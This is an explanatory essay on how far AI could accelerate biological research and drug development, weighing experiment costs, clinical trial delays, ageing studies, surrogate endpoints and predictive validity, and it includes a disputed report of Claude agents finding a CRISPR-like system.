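Researchers also disagree about whether biology needs more experiments. Brad Ringeisen of the Innovative Genomics Institute, frustrated that 90 per cent of attempts fail, sees two ways forward: automate and run far more experiments at the same failure rate, or build more precise models of disease so that fewer attempts fail. The institute prefers the second. Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences thinks most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. Beam says brute force can produce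 a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Beam has an interest in this view because Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, but the view is consistent with Amodei's argument that a few insights drive most progress.

If Beam is right, AI could speed up the most important discoveries without many more robots. But if the insights depend on surprising results, as the discovery of citrate use did, the number of experiments also matters.

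### A CRISPR-like system found in 21 hours

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool. The search used no laboratory. If all the agents ran the whole time, the total was almost 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years of full-time employment.

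Such a search suits parallel work because agents can look through different parts of a database independently. It also relies on DNA sequencing, the part of biology whose cost has fallen fastest. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the cost of reading a human genome fell more than 140,000-fold, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, while the cost of making one letter of DNA fell 200-fold, from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10 in 2024. Databases therefore contain far more genes than anyone has been able to test. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function is unknown.

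In early October, the function of the new system was still unknown. A computer can find genes that look like known ones, but researchers usually have to make the proteins and test them to learn what they do. Finding a use can take even longer, as it did with CRISPR.

The credit for the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, as CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New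 York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

The dispute affects both who gets credit and how large the speed-up was. If the agents found the system without help, they took 21 hours to make a discovery that might have taken a person years. If people told them where to look, the 21 hours exclude the time those people spent learning that the place was promising. Measuring the speed-up fairly would require a record of every human instruction and a repeat of the search without those instructions.

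### What still limits the number of experiments

Most molecular biology projects require cloning DNA, which means putting it into bacteria that copy it as they grow. Nahas estimates that each round takes at least three days. Colonies of *E. coli* take at least 14 hours to appear, and growing them into larger cultures takes another 24. Colonies of *V. natriegens* appear in six hours. If its larger cultures grew in half the time, a three-day round would shrink to 52 hours, so a bacterium that divides twice as fast would make cloning only about 1.4 times as fast.

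Cloning delays each cycle, and the price of DNA limits how many designs a laboratory can test at once. McCarty reports that the price has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein with 1,000 amino acids needs a gene 3,000 letters long, which costs about $300 at $0.10 a letter. If an AI designed 10,000 such proteins, the DNA alone would cost $3 million.

Random mutation is almost free by comparison, because bacteria make billions of variants as they grow, but these variants are all close relatives of an existing gene. To make a protein unlike any in nature, researchers have to pay for its DNA by the letter. AI is most useful for proposing such designs, so better AI will probably increase the demand for synthetic DNA faster than it reduces the cost.

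Robots and materials also cost money. Ginkgo's online laboratory, which opened in March 2026, charges at least $39 per run, so a million runs would cost at least $39 million. New robotic laboratories take years to build, and unlike new copies of an AI model, each needs a building, instruments and a steady supply of chemicals. The US Department of Energy is paying for one with 97 robots in Washington State, but it isn't due to be fully working until 2030.

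Robots also stop when something unexpected happens. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can halt work overnight, when the graduate student the system alerts is asleep. Small failure rates also add up over long procedures. If each step fails once in 1,000 times and an experiment has 100 steps, about 10 per cent of experiments fail, and a chain of 20 such experiments would finish without a failure only about 14 per cent of the time. At that failure rate, making the robots more reliable would save more time than making them faster.

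The hardest failures to fix are those that nobody notices. Many laboratory procedures give different results when different people perform them, and biologists spend much of their time finding out why. McCarty quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory in London took six months to discover that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI could have suggested that explanation on the first day, along with hundreds of others, but someone would still have had to test them. Rodriques expects people to remain closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

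## Research that waits on human and animal lives

Experiments on cells in a dish can't show whether a drug prevents heart attacks or keeps people healthy into old age. Researchers have to give the drug to animals, then to people, and wait. The wait has three causes, which larger trials and better drugs affect differently.

| Delay | Cause | Do more participants help? | Does a stronger drug help? |
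|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The disease or the effect takes years to appear | No | Only if it acts sooner |
| Statistical | Enough heart attacks, fractures or deaths have to happen | Yes | Yes |
| Institutional | Recruitment, ethics review and regulation take time | No, recruiting them takes longer | Partly, because the trial can be smaller |

### How long trials take now

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

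Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*, measured the length of individual trials in a database of 90,366 trials. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used data for 2000 to 2018 to estimate the length of each whole stage, which can include several trials.

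| Stage | Median single trial | Whole stage | Start of this stage to start of the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 7.5 months | 27.8 months | 16.6 months |
| Phase 2 | 23.3 months | 34.0 months | 27.2 months |
| Phase 3 | 22.5 months | 38.0 months | 25.9 months |
| FDA review | – | 16.2 months | 16.2 months (to approval) |
| Total | – | 116 months | 86 months |

The times in the last column are shorter because companies often start one stage before finishing the previous one, which reduces the total from 9.7 years to 7.2. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval for drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020.

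Trial length varies widely by disease. In Cho and colleagues' data, the average phase 3 trial takes 58.6 months for cancer, 30.5 for heart disease and 14.8 for vaccines.

Trials do not seem to be getting faster. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). FDA review has shortened from 26.6 months in 1992 to 9.9 months now, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), while Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for new drugs in 2024. By either figure, trials now take up most of the combined time.

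### Counting events

A trial of a drug against heart attacks learns very little from participants who never have one. Its statistical strength depends mainly on the number of events, here heart attacks, and much less on the number of people enrolled. For two groups of equal size,

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln(1 − cut in risk))²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 42 gives the trial 90 per cent power, meaning a nine in ten chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. The waiting time is then

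time = events needed / (participants × yearly event rate)

The next table assumes that 2 per cent of participants have an event each year and that everyone joins on the first day.

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Time with 10,000 people | Time with 40,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 30% | 331 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 88 | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 80% | 17 | 1 month | 8 days |

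A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. Spending more can also shorten a trial, since four times as many participants produce the events four times as fast. A purely statistical delay therefore has a λ close to 1, at least until there are no more patients to enroll.

### A drug that takes three years to act

Now suppose the drug does nothing for three years and then cuts the risk by 20 per cent. This could happen with a drug that stops new tumours from forming but has no effect on those already growing. Only events after the third year can show the benefit, so the trial takes three years plus the time from the last table.

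| Participants | Drug acts at once | Drug takes three years to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 40,000 | 1.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 400,000 | 5.5 weeks | 3.1 years |
| 4 million | 4 days | 3.0 years |

Enlarging a trial from 10,000 participants to 40,000 saves three years, but enlarging it further to 4 million saves only one more year, and no trial of any size can finish in under three years.

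Even these times are possible only if the researchers know about the lag and ignore the early events. If they counted every event from the first day, the 40,000-person trial would take about 5.4 years instead of 4.1, because three years of identical results in the two groups would dilute the difference.

The Women's Health Study gave almost 40,000 American women either low-dose aspirin or a placebo every other day. After ten years the two groups had the same rate of bowel cancer. After about 18 years the rate was 20 per cent lower in the aspirin group, and nearly all of the difference had appeared after the tenth year. A researcher who read the ten-year result in 2005 would reasonably have stopped studying whether aspirin prevents bowel cancer.

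### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Amodei attributes "a lot (though by no means all!)" of the slowness of clinical trials to evaluating drugs that barely or ambiguously work, since small benefits require huge studies. If AI designed drugs that worked very well, he thinks delays of about a year per drug would be realistic. With many drugs in parallel and "a few tries" at each problem, he thinks medicine could still change radically in five to ten years.

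The event arithmetic is on his side as far as it goes. Better drugs would cut the statistical delay, and by a lot.

The approval record fits too. The two fastest drugs in Brown and colleagues' data were osimertinib, for lung cancer, and elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis. Both target the effects of particular mutations and work well in patients who have them. They took 984 and 1,043 days from the start of human testing to approval. After allowing for other factors, drugs with accelerated approval, an FDA route for serious diseases, took three years less than others. (Part of that gain comes from using surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for the slow outcome.)

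Even the fastest of the 405 drugs took 984 days, or 2.7 years. If weak drugs were the only problem, we would expect at least a few of the excellent ones to have taken close to a year.

Osteoporosis is a harder case for Amodei's argument. Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that it has an unusually good animal model, because rats without ovaries predict how human bones will respond. As a result, 83.7 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

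The trials are slow because fractures are rare. If 0.3 per cent of participants break a hip each year, a trial of 10,000 people will have 30 hip fractures a year. Even if a drug halves the risk, the trial needs 88 fractures to detect the effect, which takes almost three years.

Teslo argues that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate variables, and that AI mostly improves the first. This is true of any single trial but less true of a whole field, because failed trials take time too. When a drug fails at the end of phase 2, which is more than four years after its first human trial by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, researchers who want to learn from the failure start again from the beginning. AI that got the drug right on the first attempt instead of the third would save two of those rounds without making any trial faster. Teslo doubts that AI can get that good without much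 more data from human trials, which arrive only as fast as the trials run.

Lags are the larger problem for Amodei's argument. With a three-year lag and 10,000 participants, a trial takes 7.2 years for a drug that cuts the risk by 20 per cent and 3.4 years for one that halves it. The more effective drug makes the trial about twice as fast, whereas with no lag it would make it almost ten times as fast. "A few tries" at such a problem would take the whole decade. Amodei accepts this for ageing, which he says needs faster methods, but the same applies to most attempts to prevent diseases that develop slowly.

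So the claim holds for diseases that occur often and treatments that act quickly. This covers a large part of medicine, including many cancers and infections.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as a fast case, which he says regulators approved in nine months. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020 and received emergency authorization in the US on 18 December. Pfizer and BioNTech started testing in April and received theirs a week before Moderna. The Pfizer vaccine received full approval, which required longer follow-up, in August 2021.

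The companies still ran all three phases, but they overlapped them and did other work at the same time:

- Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in one continuous trial, so they didn't have to design and approve each one separately.
- Some animal studies ran alongside the first human trials instead of before them.
- Factories began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments carried much of the financial risk.
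- Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

The statistical delay was short because the vaccines worked well and the virus was widespread. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, 185 in the placebo group fell ill and 11 in the vaccine group. In Pfizer's, with about 44,000, the numbers were 162 and 8. For a vaccine that prevents 95 per cent of cases, nine cases are enough for 90 per cent power. The trials continued until there were far more, which gave a more precise estimate and time to watch for side effects. The FDA wanted safety data on half of the participants for at least two months after their last dose.

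Infections were so common during Moderna's vaccine trial that about 5.7 per cent of the placebo group would have fallen ill in a year. When infections fell in Britain in the spring of 2020, the Oxford team feared that its vaccine trial might produce no result.

Other conditions were also unusual. Researchers had worked on mRNA for decades and had learned from earlier coronaviruses how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. The illness appears within days of infection, so there was almost no biological delay. Volunteers were plentiful, and Moderna enrolled its 30,000 in under three months. The median trial in 2025 took more than 16 months to fill its places, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials.

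Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have taken about two months. Two months after its first injection, Moderna had reported neutralizing antibodies in eight volunteers. Authorizing the vaccine then would have turned out well, but hundreds of millions of people would have received it on very little evidence. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could have shown sooner whether the vaccine protected people, but not whether it caused rare harms. One such harm, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart), became apparent only in the spring of 2021, after millions of doses. It affected about one in 25,000 young males after the second dose, too few for the trials to detect.

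The episode shows that overlapping the stages of research and spending more money can save a lot of time when the biology is fast. A similar effort against dementia would enroll its trial participants in three months and then wait years for results.

### Recruitment, review and a possible jam

Institutional delay is the part of the wait that governments and companies could remove without any scientific discovery. Some of it is waiting between steps. The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

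In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Teslo reports that sites there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the US, where the FDA also examines the plan. The estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

The US tried to speed up the other end of the process with a voucher that promised FDA review in one to two months. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. The agency had awarded 22 vouchers when the commissioner who created the scheme left in May 2026, and has awarded none since, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The health department says the pilot continues, but *FDA appears to pause controversial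 speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) describes it as quietly shelved.

By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a six-week review would cut almost 15 months from the 7.2 years between the first human trial and approval. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools for designing trials and finding patients could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20 per cent, which would save about another 14 months. Together, the two changes would bring the total down to 4.8 years. That is a worthwhile saving, but it makes drug development only 1.5 times as fast.

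AI could also make the institutional delay worse. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he worries drug discovery will speed up so much that the approval pipeline jams. About one in seven drugs that enter phase 1 now reaches an FDA application. If AI made all of these drugs succeed, the FDA would receive about seven times as many applications, even if companies started no additional trials. Amodei wants lighter rules for drugs whose benefits are obvious. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), by contrast, warns that companies will use faster discovery to argue for shorter trials and weaker evidence.

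Both worries are reasonable, and they concern different drugs. Regulators can tell which kind a drug is only after some testing.

### Waiting for mice to die

Mice live about ten times as long as their generation time, so experiments on ageing take far longer than experiments on heredity. In the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds, three laboratories give the same drug to mice and record when they die. Half of the untreated mice die within about two and a half years, and the longest-lived survive well over three. A project that needed five such experiments in a row would take more than 15 years.

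The programme's best-known result came partly from a delay. Its researchers wanted to test rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, but needed more than a year to find a way to keep it stable in food. By then the mice were 600 days old, roughly 60 in human terms. The drug still raised the age by which 90 per cent of the mice had died, by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. The researchers published the result in 2009, about four years after the mice were born.

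A laboratory with a stock of old mice can therefore test some drugs in half the usual time, but not drugs that mice must start taking in youth.

The same experiment in people would take most of a career. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If a drug slowed ageing by 10 per cent in people who started taking it at 50, at 60 they would have the risk of a 59-year-old.

| Years of treatment | Cut in yearly risk of death | Deaths needed to detect it |
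|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 560,000 |
| 10 | 8% | 5,600 |
| 20 | 16% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 23% | 620 |

About 0.5 per cent of 50-year-olds die each year, so detecting the benefit after one year would take more than 100 million participants. Detecting it after ten years would take nearly half a million. The biological and statistical delays are hard to separate here because the effect exists from the start but is at first too small to detect.

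A much stronger drug would be easier to test, as Amodei's argument predicts. If it halved the speed of ageing, about 900 deaths in the fifth year would be enough to show the difference, and a trial with 120,000 participants would have that many. Nobody has a drug like that. Supporters of metformin, a diabetes drug that might slow ageing slightly, have proposed a smaller trial that would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. It would count new diseases as well as deaths, because there would be too few deaths to show an effect on their own.

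### Preventing Alzheimer's disease

Amyloid, a protein that most researchers suspect plays a role in Alzheimer's disease, begins to build up in the brain 15 to 20 years before the first symptoms. A drug that prevents the disease might have to start working early in that period.

The A4 study tested an antibody called solanezumab in 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had raised amyloid but no symptoms. It enrolled its first participants in 2014, treated each person for about four and a half years, and reported in 2023 that the drug had not slowed their mental decline. At nine years each, three such trials, each designed using the results of the last, would take 27 years.

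A better drug would have given a better result, but not a much earlier one. Even a perfect preventive drug looks no better than a placebo until people on the placebo start to decline, and healthy 70-year-olds decline slowly. Researchers can get results sooner by choosing participants at higher risk, such as those with more amyloid, but then they learn less about whether the drug would work in everyone else.

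AI could design enough candidates to fill twenty such trials at once, but any idea that depended on the trials' results would still have to wait for them.

### Harms that appear late

Proving that a drug is safe can take longer than proving that it works, and a more effective drug isn't any quicker to prove safe. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines recommend treating about 1,500 people before approval, only 100 of them for a full year.

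If AI produces drugs so effective that a trial of 200 people can prove their benefit, the size and length of the trial will depend on what is needed to test safety. Companies could release such drugs early and keep monitoring patients, as they already do with some cancer treatments. CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a tumour, was first approved in 2017, based on trials of about a hundred patients or fewer. By the end of 2023, the FDA knew of 22 cases of a new cancer of the immune cells among patients who had received more than 27,000 doses. That is about one case per 1,200 doses, so a trial of 100 patients would probably have no cases. The agency asks developers of such therapies to follow patients for 15 years.

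This is clearly a good trade-off for people with a deadly cancer, but it would be a worse one for healthy 40-year-olds taking a pill to live longer.

Harm to children can take even longer to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, believing it prevented miscarriages. In 1971, doctors in Boston described eight young women, aged 14 to 22, with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES. About one in 1,000 exposed daughters develops the cancer. Even a trial with a million mothers would not have revealed it for over a decade, because the daughters had to grow up first.

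Observing effects on grandchildren takes two human generations, or about 54 years. The first children from gene-edited embryos were born in China in 2018. If they have children at the average age, the earliest direct evidence of how the edits affect the next generation will come in the mid-2040s.

### A preschool and the next forty years

Some research outside medicine also has to wait for people to grow up. Between 1962 and 1967, researchers on the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan, assigned 123 poor Black children, largely at random, to either a high-quality preschool or no preschool, to learn whether two years of good teaching could change the children's lives.

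The preschool children gained in IQ at first, but most of the advantage had gone a few years after they started school. By age 40, however, 77 per cent of them had finished high school, compared with 60 per cent of the others, and 36 per cent had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55 per cent of the others.

No amount of analysis in 1970 could have produced the arrest figures. Studying many more than 123 children would have made the estimates much more reliable, but it would not have produced the results for middle age any sooner. AI tutors could change classrooms within months, and schools could try a thousand versions at once, but researchers comparing them would still have to wait until the 2060s to see how today's four-year-olds are doing at 40.

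A study that takes 40 years measures the effect of a programme in the world of 40 years ago, so its result may no longer matter much by the time it arrives. Most of the children in the Perry preschool study who didn't get a place stayed at home, whereas many poor American children now attend some kind of preschool. The faster AI changes the world, the less useful such a result is to schools deciding what to do next.

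## Replacing slow experiments with faster ones

A prevention trial that takes ten years could take months if an early measurement reliably predicted who would fall ill. Doctors already use such measurements when they prescribe statins to lower cholesterol without waiting to see who has a heart attack. AI can't make patients age faster, but it might find quicker experiments that answer the same questions, as Van Hofwegen's team did for citrate-eating bacteria. How much this would speed up medicine depends on how well the quick result predicts the slow one.

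### Better tests or more candidates

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled drug discovery as a search for rare good candidates with an imperfect test. The test could be a reaction in a dish, an experiment on mice or an expert's hunch. Its predictive validity is the correlation between candidates' results in the test and their results in people. A validity of 1 means the test ranks candidates exactly as human trials would, and 0 means it is no better than picking them at random.

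The model has four steps:

1. Each candidate has a test score and a human score, which is how well it would work in people. Both scores follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average.
2. A candidate succeeds if its human score is above a fixed bar. If 1 per cent of all candidates are good enough, the bar is at 2.3.
3. A company keeps only the candidates with the highest test scores. If it tests ten times as many, it can be ten times as choosy.
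4. The success rate is the share of the kept candidates whose human scores are above the bar.

On average, a candidate's human score is its test score multiplied by the correlation. If the correlation is 0.4 and the company keeps the one in 1,000 candidates with the highest test scores, those candidates have an average test score of 3.4 and an average human score of 1.3. That average is below the bar, but candidates vary enough that 14 per cent of those kept succeed.

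If the company tests ten times as many candidates and keeps the best one in 10,000, the average test score rises to 4.0 and the average human score to 1.6. If it instead finds a slightly better test, with a correlation of 0.5, the average human score rises more, to 1.7.

| Correlation with results in people | Success rate, best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
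| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

Raising an almost useless test's correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the success rate, while testing 100 times as many candidates raises it by less than a third. Starting from 0.4, a gain of 0.1 still raises the success rate more than testing ten times as many candidates, but not 100 times as many. Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in testing over much of the range they studied, although many people in the industry would consider that gain too small to notice.

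Several mediocre tests can't easily replace one good one. In another of their examples, a company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good drug it finds. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it has to screen 70. Adding a second test can even lower the success rate if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in people.

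An AI that designed a million more molecules for a poor test would mostly find ones that pass the test but don't help patients. Abundant AI labour would probably do more for medicine by inventing better tests.

### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years, a nearly 100-fold fall in total. Scannell and co-authors named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

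The tools improved enormously over the same decades. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. In the model, a small fall in predictive validity can cancel a huge increase in the number of candidates, so the two trends are compatible.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that tests got worse even as science improved because good tests fall out of use. Once a test has led to effective drugs for a disease, companies move on to diseases with poorer tests, and they keep using those tests because the diseases remain uncured. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers also tried new drugs on patients much sooner. Those trials were slow and often badly controlled, but a drug's effects in some patients are an excellent guide to its effects in others.

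Nobody has measured how predictive validity has changed over time, so this explanation is still a hypothesis, but today's tests are weak in places. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomized trials in people. It reports no evidence that animal results carry over for stroke. Another possible cause is what Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which every new drug has to compete with all the good old ones.

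The decline has at least slowed. Approvals picked up from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better tests for rare diseases and particular types of cancer with simple genetic causes. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But costs are still rising. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts them at more than $3.5 billion per new drug, while Deloitte puts them at $2.67 billion for large companies in 2025. Deloitte estimates that the industry's return on research has recovered to 7.0 per cent, but that it would be only 2.9 per cent without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

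### Short-lived animals and organoids

Researchers have several ways to avoid a slow experiment, and each one depends on slow data that someone else has already collected.

| Substitute | Wait that it shortens | Slow data it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived animals | Lifespans | Effects of the same treatments in longer-lived species |
| Organoids | Animal studies, some early trials | Patients' responses to the same drugs |
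| Surrogate endpoints | Heart attacks, relapses, deaths | Past trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome |
| Ageing clocks | Decades of ageing | Samples from people whose later health is on record |
| Virtual cells | Laboratory work on cells | Measurements of real cells after many different changes |
| Simulated patients | Animal studies, parts of trials | Detailed measurements of real patients |
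| Human-challenge trials | Natural infections | Field trials of similar vaccines |

Markov Bio calls physical stand-ins for patients "simulacra" and distinguishes them from tools for reading or altering cells. The reading tools have improved fastest. Researchers could profile 50,000 worm cells at once in 2017 and 4 million human cells by 2020, but measuring a stand-in more precisely doesn't make it more like a patient.

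The worm *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks, so five lifespan experiments in a row take less than four months, while the same series in mice takes more than 15 years. Some results carry over well between species. Rapamycin lengthens life in yeast, worms, flies and mice. But resveratrol, a substance found in red wine, lengthened the lives of short-lived killifish and not those of healthy mice in the Interventions Testing Program. No drug has yet been shown to lengthen healthy people's lives, so the animal results can't be compared with human ones.

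Organoids are tiny pieces of tissue grown from human cells. In a small 2018 study of advanced digestive cancers, drugs that failed on organoids from a patient's tumour always failed in the patient, and drugs that worked on the organoids worked in the patient 88 per cent of the time. Growing tumour organoids and testing drugs on them takes weeks, so a doctor could rule out useless drugs without trying each one on the patient for months.

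A related device, the liver chip, grows human liver cells in small channels with flowing fluid. In a test on 27 drugs, it detected 87 per cent of those that harm the liver and raised no false alarms. The researchers knew which drugs were harmful because those drugs had already injured people.

Both successes concern effects that appear quickly in one kind of tissue. Most organoids have no blood supply or immune system, and researchers can't observe memory loss in a cluster of brain cells. They can use an organoid to test whether an Alzheimer's drug removes a protein, but not whether removing it helps patients.

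### CAST and other surrogate endpoints

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of a slow outcome, involved irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and a portable monitor could show this within days. Many doctors prescribed the drugs for this reason, although no large trial had shown that they saved lives.

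The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients in whom the drug succeeded by this surrogate measure entered the main trial, where they received either the drug or a placebo at random.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
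| Deaths in an average of ten months | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, killing about one extra patient for every 21 treated. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when they stopped after more early deaths among patients taking it.

The extra beats were a sign of damaged heart muscle. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and because they slowed electrical signals in the heart, they could also set off a deadly rhythm. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but a surrogate works only if a drug's effect on the marker also predicts its effect on the outcome. An AI looking for drugs that suppressed extra beats more strongly would have improved its score on the surrogate, and might have found drugs that killed more people.

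The amount of HIV in the blood has proved a reliable surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. It falls within weeks of effective treatment, whereas AIDS can take years to develop. In a trial published in 1997, adding a third drug to the usual two suppressed the virus far better, and 6 per cent of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those on two. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent in one year as such combinations spread. The FDA has since approved new HIV drugs mainly on the basis of virus levels after 24 to 48 weeks.

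This surrogate probably works because the virus causes the disease and the drugs help by suppressing it. An earlier marker, the number of CD4 immune cells, was less reliable. In Concorde, a trial with 1,749 participants, people who took the drug zidovudine early kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years 92 per cent of the early group and 94 per cent of the others were alive.

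Even an established surrogate can mislead when a drug works in a new way. Torcetrapib lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by about 25 per cent and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent. In a trial with 15,000 participants, 93 people who took it died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. AI would presumably propose many drugs that work in new ways, so the surrogates doctors trust for older drugs may be least reliable for the drugs AI proposes.

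Of 46 cancer treatments that the FDA approved early based on a surrogate measure, usually whether tumours shrank or stopped growing, only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in later trials after more than five years.

### Ageing clocks

An ageing clock estimates a person's biological age, usually from chemical marks on DNA in the blood. If such a clock were a valid surrogate, a trial of an anti-ageing drug could take two years instead of several decades.

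The first widely used clock, which Steve Horvath published in 2013, estimates calendar age to within about four years. That accuracy doesn't validate the clock, because one that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless. It would give a heavy smoker and a marathon runner of the same age the same result. Newer clocks therefore predict death or physical decline. DunedinPACE, for example, estimates how fast a person is ageing. Its developers needed two decades of repeated health measurements from about 1,000 New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973.

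These newer clocks predict who will fall ill or die sooner, but extra heartbeats did too. The harder test is whether a treatment that slows the clock also lengthens life. In the CALERIE trial, healthy adults ate about 12 per cent less for two years. Their ageing slowed by 2 to 3 per cent on the DunedinPACE clock, but two other clocks showed no clear change. Researchers can't settle the disagreement until they know how long the participants live.

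### Virtual cells, simulated patients and deliberate infection

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a real cell will respond to a drug or a change in its genes. It could replace days or weeks of laboratory work with minutes of computing. McCarty argues that computation alone can't produce one, because biologists still can't predict simple results, such as whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene. Living things also vary in ways a model would have to explain. When researchers deleted the gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40 per cent died as newborns and the rest seemed normal.

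In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared very simple formulas with several AI models that predict how changing genes affects a cell. One formula predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one separately, and none of the AI models did better. Newer models may have overtaken the formulas, and they could improve quickly because the measurements they need come from fast experiments on cells. But even a perfect virtual cell would replace only experiments on cells, which are not the slowest step in medicine.

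Simulated patients have replaced animal tests in at least one case. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients for testing the software that controls insulin pumps. Its developers had measured in detail how real people's bodies process a meal. Blood sugar responds within hours, so they could repeatedly check the simulator against reality. A simulator of dementia would need decades of data for each check.

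In a human-challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on the results of such a trial. Challenge trials can also predict how well a vaccine will work in a larger, conventional trial. In a challenge trial of about 100 people in Oxford, a later typhoid vaccine prevented 55 per cent of cases by the main definition of typhoid and 87 per cent by one closer to how clinics diagnose it. In a conventional trial of 20,000 children in Nepal, the same vaccine prevented 82 per cent. Challenge trials are ethical only for infections that are mild or that doctors can reliably cure, and they can't be used for diseases that aren't infections.

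### Drugs discovered with AI

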